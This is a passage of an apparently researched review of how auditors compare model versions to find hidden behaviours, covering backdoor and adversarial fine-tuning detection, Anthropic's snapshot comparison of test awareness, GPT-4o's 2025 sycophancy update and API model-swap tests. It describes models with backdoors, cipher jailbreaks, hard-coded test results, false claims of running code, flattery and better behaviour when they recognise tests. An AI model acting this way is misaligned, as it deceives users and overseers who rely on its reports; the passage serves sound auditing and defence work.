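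None of AuditBench's 12 tools compares the suspect model with the original Llama. The steering tools subtract one set of activations from another, but both sets come from the suspect model, on two different prompts. The logit lens compares a middle layer of the suspect model with its final layer. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary comes from the original Llama, but the tool lists the latents that are active in the suspect model, whether or not training changed them. AuditBench can therefore show how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, but not from access to an earlier version.

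The introspection adapter is closer to a comparison of versions, because it learned from many fine-tuned copies of the base model. It succeeded in 59 per cent of audits of the same models, six points ahead of the next-best tool. But the current AuditBench paper reports a score of 58.0 per cent, which would cut that lead to about one point if the scores are comparable.

### Why good evidence may not help

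Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can supply useful evidence without improving the audit, sometimes because the auditing agent doesn't use it. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could make the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did.

The agent can also fail to interpret what it sees. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The agent saw autoencoder latents about the input and output formats of programming contests, but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

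A tool can distract an agent from better lines of enquiry. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation.

The autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Success rose from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16, because latents about governance and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy. Having a helper write the opening words of the model's answers worked in 15 of 16 audits.

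Comparing versions might reduce some of this noise by removing whatever the two versions share. But the results can be hard to interpret, as with the list in which "chocolate" and "decimal" were clues to hidden biases. The best evidence that comparison helps a whole audit is still the experiment by Minder and colleagues. Their agent found a model's broad aim more than twice as often with the Activation Difference Lens as by chat alone, though the models had unusually uniform training data.

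### Knowing what to ask both versions

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an online service, which customers can use to remove a model's safeguards. The company has the original model, the fine-tuned model and the customer's data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how well an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 could use these to detect attacks. They fine-tuned GPT models with eight published attacks and five harmless datasets. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how many audits of attacks the agent flagged when the score threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1 per cent of audits of harmless models.

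| What the agent could use | Attacks flagged (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 0.85 |
| Both of these | 20.3 | 0.79 |
| Both, and a harmfulness test it could adapt | 47.7 | 0.87 |
| All tools | 56.2 | 0.81 |

Questioning both versions was barely better than guessing, because many of the attacks work only on requests in a particular form. One model had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and sent both versions an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model didn't understand it, but the fine-tuned one answered. The comparison confirmed the attack, but the agent needed the training data to write the request.

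The ranking of the best two sets of tools is uncertain. Each set was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a single audit. If no false alarms are allowed, the detection rate drops from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent with all tools, but only from 47.7 to 45.3 per cent with the adaptable test. Egler and colleagues never gave the agent the new version without the old one, so the results don't show how much the old version contributed.

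An auditor without the training data can still detect some of these attacks. Shenoy and colleagues applied their introspection adapter to nine models trained to answer requests in different ciphers. In 57.8 per cent of runs, one of the adapter's five guesses identified that the model would comply with harmful requests. The adapter never mentioned the ciphers.

### A language model as reviewer

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model review updates to Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that writes code. In the backdoored updates, a secret phrase made the code send web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". The reviewer read a brief describing what the update should change, six example tasks, and one page of tables computed from the weight difference. The tables list the tokens the update affects most and how many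 clean fine-tunes affect them the same way.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the changed address correctly in all 40. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. A short rule-based program reading the same page did nearly as well. Its average accuracy on updates that should and shouldn't be flagged was 88.8 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent for the reviewer. This difference could be due to chance, so most of the success seems to come from the comparison rather than the reviewer's judgement.

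Comparing outputs worked at least as well as comparing weights. Bulut ran both versions on the six example tasks, none of which contained the secret phrase, and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates. For LoRA adapters, the reviewer flagged 41 of 48 from the outputs and none from the weights.

Comparison alone can't establish whether the owner wanted a change, but the brief can help. When the brief said that the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 updates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared a chat model with its base without such a brief. The comparison indicated that chat training had changed how the model handled topics sensitive in China, but not whether anyone had intended the change.

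The weight-based review did much worse on some other backdoors, catching 6 of 15 that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Bulut didn't test a backdoor whose maker knew the method. In an earlier experiment, Bulut had given a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The language model picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs that also contained a clean one, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. Auditors seldom have a clean version to compare against.

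### The base model as a control

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can use the base model in another way. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

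R = behaviour score when a share p can change / behaviour score when all can change.

This was tried on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely says it has run code. With 5 per cent of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had never found in the model.

A value of R means little without a comparison, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. For seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3-14B itself as the control. The method distinguished all seven from the control, most clearly when between 10 and 20 per cent of the weights could change. The training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. For instance, the examples for the model that opposed AI regulation were dismissive of a company's safety checks.

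The method doesn't always need the base model. In other tests, the control was an unrelated model or a different behaviour in the same model, as with Qwen's false reports of running code. Kane and colleagues chose the seven AuditBench models partly because those models showed their behaviours clearly. They didn't test the method in a realistic audit. An auditor who suspects nothing in particular would have to try one behaviour after another.

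### Describing the differences between two sets of answers

Asking a language model to compare answers requires neither a suspicion nor access to the weights. Kempf and colleagues collected answers from two versions to 1,000 real user messages. Their method has four steps:

1. For each message, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
2. A program groups similar differences.
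3. A language model summarises each group in one sentence, such as "uses more tables".
4. The method attributes the habit to whichever version most of the differences in the group pointed to.

They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a separate language model. The method runs both sets of answers through that model and identifies latents that are active more often on one set than on the other. Neither method uses the internals of the two versions.

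Kempf and colleagues judged the descriptions by three criteria: whether they hold for new answers, whether they are interesting, and whether they are neither too narrow nor too vague. For the first, a language model checked each description against answers to 500 new messages, which gives two numbers:

frequency = pairs where the description applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it applies and names the right version / pairs where it applies.

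Separating how often a description applies from how accurately it identifies the model version matters for rare behaviour. One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4 per cent), but identified the right version every time. A single score combining both measures could rank it no higher than a common difference that barely distinguishes the versions.

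Three language models rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 for interest and level of detail. The two methods, one using a language model and the other an autoencoder, were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interest, but the language model's descriptions were broader. For example, a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7 per cent in the older version. The language model described this as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more "|" and "-" characters. Only the language model reported that the financial-advice model's answers had become much shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

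Both methods missed the behaviour planted in a second test model, which assumed that its user was a woman. Instead, they reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. On closer inspection, Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated its assumption in the answers they had collected. A tool that reads only answers can't find a behaviour that those answers don't show. The three criteria also apply only to the differences a method reports, so a method can score well and still miss the most important one.

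### What OpenAI missed in 2025

OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4o before a well-known failure, but it measured the wrong things. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

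OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The standard tests looked good, but no test measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

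User approval was a poor check because it was also part of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable, and it can then do well in a trial that measures whether people like it.

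A broad comparison of ordinary answers might have caught the change, because the change wasn't hidden. OpenAI's account doesn't mention making this comparison, or comparing the versions' activations or weights. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

### Style and substance on a leaderboard

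Comparing versions could also show whether a model that people prefer has really improved. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and a version that other researchers had trained further with SimPO, a method that trains a model on people's preferences between answers. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the SimPO version scored 20 points higher, which equates to winning about 53 per cent of votes against the original.

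Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that much of the gain may come from style. When LMArena corrects its scores for style, the overall lead falls only from 20 points to 15, but in mathematics a 10-point lead becomes a 12-point deficit. Style therefore accounts for about a quarter of the overall gain and all of the gain in mathematics. This evidence comes from LMArena's correction, not from comparing the models' internals.

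When the researchers compared the two versions directly with a crosscoder, they found no latents that clearly belonged to only one. They suggest SimPO mostly adjusted existing behaviors. The crosscoder may also have been too insensitive to detect any, since ordinary crosscoders often miss small updates. The researchers then compared each version with the original base model and found 113 latents specific to Gemma-2-9b-it and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these latents by subject.

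Boughorbel and colleagues report that the share of latents for safety rose by 32.8 per cent and the share for language skills by 43.8 per cent, but both increases are based on very few latents. The safety share went from 16.1 to 21.4 per cent, which is about 18 latents in one version and 20 in the other. For language skills, the counts are about 7 and 8. Either result could disappear if the crosscoder were slightly different, or if the language model that sorted the latents had classified a few of them differently.

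### Comparing snapshots before release

Developers often publish comparisons between a new model and earlier ones on fixed tests. In 2026, for example, Anthropic tested whether its models would admit to having hidden code changes from an automated grader. When asked to summarise such sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2 per cent of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Tests like this can show whether a known problem has improved, but they rarely reveal new problems.

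Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a more open-ended comparison. Anthropic had noticed that, as training went on, the model remarked more often that it was being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

Anthropic used the same sparse autoencoder to compare activity inside an early snapshot of a model and the final version. It ran both versions on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself, and ranked the autoencoder's latents by how much their activity had increased. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the rise in that set couldn't have come from the model's remarks about being tested.

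Anthropic also used logit diff amplification to exaggerate the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model described the scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. It was also blunter. Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against sycophancy and warns that more of this training could make a model rude.

The comparison gave Anthropic specific latents to test by steering. Without steering, the new model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios. Suppressing the latents from the comparison, or other directions Anthropic suspected of representing tests, mostly led to misbehaviour in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios, and in 8 to 9 per cent at most. Suppressing ten random latents never caused misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part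 of the new model's good behaviour, but probably not all of it. In a separate test about financial crimes, suppressing the same directions caused no misbehaviour.

These results have limits. Anthropic adjusted the steering strength by trial and error, and steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. The latents only weakly predicted whether the early snapshot would misbehave in a given scenario. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out deception.

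The results of the comparison depended heavily on the choice of text. On ordinary chat questions, the latents that increased most were related to conversation formatting, and on documents like those from the model's original training, very little changed. Anthropic found the latents related to testing because it already suspected that the model recognised tests, and ran the comparison on scenarios designed to test it. Outside auditors could have used the same scenarios, but they would have needed Anthropic to give them the early snapshot.

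## Can an outsider tell that a model was changed without notice?

Most people use a commercial model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. They can't download any version of the model, and the provider can replace it without changing its name. The provider might do this to improve the model, or to save money by using a smaller one or quantising the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits. Someone who saved answers before the change can compare them with new ones. But a model that picks its words at random rarely gives the same long answer twice, so a difference between answers isn't enough to show that the model changed.

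### Comparing saved answers with new ones

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The auditor collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, then repeats this later with the same settings. If the model's weights are public, the first set of answers can come from a copy the auditor runs.

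The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. Let A be the average similarity between two old answers, B between two new answers, and C between an old answer and a new one. The test statistic is

A + B − 2C.

If the model hasn't changed, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero.

Suppose the old answers to a prompt are "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", and the new ones are "a dog sat down" and "a dog ran off". The old answers match in three positions and the new ones in two. The four old-new pairs match in 2, 0, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 0.75. The statistic is 3 + 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 3.5.

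To judge whether 3.5 is unusually high, the auditor mixes the old and new answers, splits them into two groups again, and recalculates. The other two ways of splitting these four answers give −1 and −2.5. The real split has the highest value, but with only three possible splits, that would happen one time in three even if the model had not changed. Hundreds of answers allow enough splits for the auditor to report a change only when the real value is among the highest 5 per cent, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5 per cent.

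With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that makes their text traceable). When a Llama model was fine-tuned with one pass through 1,000 samples of computer code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs more than half the time.

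In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

A provider that wants to avoid detection can use the changed model for only some of its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantised Llama model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the test detected the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

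### Tests that need a single token

Some services also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, because the provider processes requests in varying batches and on different machines. To reduce this noise, the auditor repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and compares the old and new averages. If "the" goes from −1.20 to −1.26 and "a" from −2.50 to −2.40, the changes are 0.06 and 0.10 in size, for an average difference of 0.08. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the results between the old and new groups to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

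The researchers tried this on 290 versions of five open models, each altered by slight fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares the method with two that use only text, including the cost of hourly checks for a year at 2025 prices.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
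| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect, probably because it changed the weights much less. In one small model, the first LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than the first step of full fine-tuning. The test also requires log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the services the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them.

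*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gets similar sensitivity from text alone by using prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. The method depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature τ, a token with logit z₁ is exp((z₁ − z₂)/τ) times as likely as one with logit z₂. If two tokens are tied and an update raises one logit by 0.01, that token becomes only 1.01 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1. At 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model gives that reply almost every time.

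To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose replies differ. Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they would otherwise be extremely rare. The researchers found at least one on 78 per cent of 131 commercial services. They then recorded 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and later checked for changes with three new replies to each. If the model hasn't changed, three replies from an exact tie will all be the same a quarter of the time, so matching replies to a single prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would give matching replies in only about one in 1,000 checks.

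The method detected changes with an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. For models changed by a single fine-tuning step, the AUC was 0.87. The best earlier text-only method reached an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

### What an alarm means

Nobody knows how many of the alarms at real providers were correct. The researchers used log probabilities to check 189 services every hour, for a combined total of about 43 years. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. They asked four companies about some of these. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly.

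The test with tied tokens found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

A test can also report a changed model when an honest provider has left the weights alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own temperature, hidden instructions and software, usually without documenting them. A test that compares the service with a single set-up can therefore mistake one of these choices for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore such choices. It flagged 78 per cent of cases in which the researchers had swapped the model and 8 per cent of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the same model had been set to reason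 for more or less time.

Comparing a service with its past behavior works best when the service is normally stable. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that providers of the same named model differ greatly in stability. Resellers are especially hard to monitor because, as *KBF* (2026) notes, they often change the services they pass requests to. The auditor may also have nobody to question, since *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that only one of the 17 unofficial resellers it examined named the legal entity behind it.

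### Why rare behaviour escapes

Suppose someone has planted a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 1,000. The probability that 500 random prompts all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If a changed behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million if it appears on one in a million. Random prompts may never include a trigger that is a long secret phrase. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the trigger. It also shows, much as Goldwasser and colleagues did for classifiers, that a trigger can depend on secret information in a way that prevents any practical tester from finding it, however many prompts they send.

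Seeing the behaviour once may not be enough either. A two-sample test compares averages, and one strange answer among 250 barely changes them. Someone would have to read that answer and recognise it as strange.

The sensitive tests can still help if the provider has promised not to change the model. Training a model to respond to a trigger usually changes its other answers a little, so an auditor may detect that training took place without finding the trigger. If the provider has announced an update, the tests will detect a change whether or not the update contains a backdoor. A provider can also put the trigger outside the model, using a filter that sends any message containing a secret phrase to a second model, which would leave all other answers unchanged.

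### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor with access to the developer's records can check what went into an update instead of looking for its effects. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over the training data in the order used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor then repeats the training between two consecutive checkpoints, starting from the first. If the declared data is complete, the result should be very close to the second checkpoint.

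It won't match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Let W₀ and W₁ be the two checkpoints and Ŵ₁ the auditor's result. The auditor calculates

error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / average of ‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ and ‖W₁ − W₀‖,

which compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved. If the weights moved by about 10 in both runs and the results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1 per cent. An error of 40 per cent would suggest that the developer had done something else.

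Repeating the training would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage slowly fades. For each stretch of training, the auditor takes a small sample of the texts the developer declared and checks that the loss on them falls at the right checkpoint, compared with the loss on texts the developer held back from training. Sampling 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

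Choi and colleagues tested both checks mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million weights and 18 checkpoints. The table shows how an auditor could catch different kinds of false account.

| What the developer did | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Joined the records of two separate runs | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between real ones | No fall in loss on the data supposedly used there |
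| Left out some of the declared data | Too many declared texts with no fall in loss |
| Added undeclared data | Re-running the affected stretch |

Added data is the hardest change to catch, and it matters most for a hidden behaviour. The auditor can't test the model's memory of texts the developer hasn't disclosed, so the only way to detect them is to re-run the training. In the experiments, re-running a stretch of training exposed additions equal to 50 per cent of its data when the extra text was of the same kind, or 5 per cent when it was computer code. These additions also moved the weights further than usual, which showed the auditor where to look. But the researchers say their method can't detect a small addition, such as the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, or a small direct edit to the weights.

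Checking at random, like sending random prompts, can easily miss a small change. If a developer tampered with 100 of 1,000 stretches, re-running 20 stretches chosen at random has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that was altered. If the developer tampered with only one, the chance is 2 per cent.

A dishonest developer might also look for a second, innocuous dataset that could have produced the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues set the random starting weights and the order of the data using a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single record. A forger who replaces one record therefore gets a different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints. This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own data during training.

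### Records that are harder to fake

In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer must commit to the checkpoints before anyone knows which stretches of training the auditor will repeat. The developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints on a blockchain, and the next block determines the random choice of stretches. The developer therefore can't prepare honest records for only those stretches.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) stores a signed entry for every training update, containing a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also reruns randomly chosen updates. An auditor can then ask whether a particular data record was used or left out. For a model with two billion weights, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a concealed program running on the developer's own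 computers, which is a strong assumption to make about anyone under suspicion.

These checks still have to allow for rounding differences or leave some steps unrepeated. Rounding differences arise because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every such calculation so that different kinds of computer produce exactly the same result. An auditor who repeats a training step can then treat even a one-bit difference as evidence that something is wrong.

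They used this method to train a model with 1.6 billion weights and published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. The exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than usual. Partly for this reason, they trained on far less text than the makers of a comparable open model did, and their model did worse on standard tests.

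Exact arithmetic also reduces the computation needed to settle disputes. In *Verde* (2025), two parties run what should be the same training, and a referee looks for the first checkpoint where their results differ. The parties then repeat only the stretch leading up to that checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often, until the referee finds the exact step where the results diverge. With 100 checkpoints at each stage, this means repeating about 1 per cent of the training.

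Even a perfect check shows only that the declared data produced the model. If that data contains poisoned examples, the training will pass the check, and the auditor still has to find them.

### When a customer supplies the data

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has to decide whether each update is dangerous, even though it doesn't have to verify what data went into the update. Egler and colleagues, whose auditing agent compared fine-tuned models with their originals, cite an attack that removed a model's safeguards with only ten training examples. Checking examples one at a time can miss these attacks, because each example may look harmless.

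At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the agent flagged 20.3 per cent of attacks when it could question both versions and read individual examples, and 43.7 per cent when it also had a tool that summarised the whole dataset. One attack placed its harmful examples in just 1 per cent of the dataset, so an agent reading a few lines would probably miss them. When its only tool was a standard set of 330 harmful requests, the agent flagged 19.4 per cent of attacks. Some false alarms had a real basis, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards.

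The weight difference may be a stronger signal when the harmful data is of a familiar kind. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a model's weight change with a bank of reference fine-tunes. It reports an average AUC of 0.995 across four base models for distinguishing harmful fine-tunes from benign ones when 5 per cent of the training data was harmful. The harmful examples showed open compliance with harmful requests, so this result is weak evidence about attacks whose examples all look innocent.

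A customer's data might also bias a model on one task without any secret trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after training on a list of tasks, then compares the two versions' answers on the tasks that seem to have changed. An attacker can avoid detection by choosing a task that isn't on the list, and words from legitimate training can cause false alarms. The study concludes that keeping the base version makes this kind of audit possible.

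### What auditors can demand in late 2026

Checking a model's training doesn't show that customers are getting that model. Secure hardware can help by isolating a running program and producing a signed statement of which code and weights it has loaded. If a provider published a hash of the weights, customers could tell when the weights changed without having access to them. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way and found that it handled 3 per cent less text per second under heavy load, and 15 per cent less with one request at a time. Customers would have to trust the hardware maker, and the provider would have to agree to offer the service.

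The EU AI Act gives a regulator more access than a customer has, but it doesn't clearly cover earlier versions of a model. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 91 lets it request documentation and any other information it needs to check that a developer is following the law. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Neither article mentions earlier versions, base weights or saved checkpoints, or requires developers to keep them. The Commission could argue that it needs them for an investigation, but a developer might dispute this or have already deleted them.

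No US federal law gives outside auditors a comparable right, so auditors depend on what developers agree to share. Ordinary customers have no right to earlier versions under either system. Unless the weights are public, the only record customers can count on after an update is the answers they saved before it.
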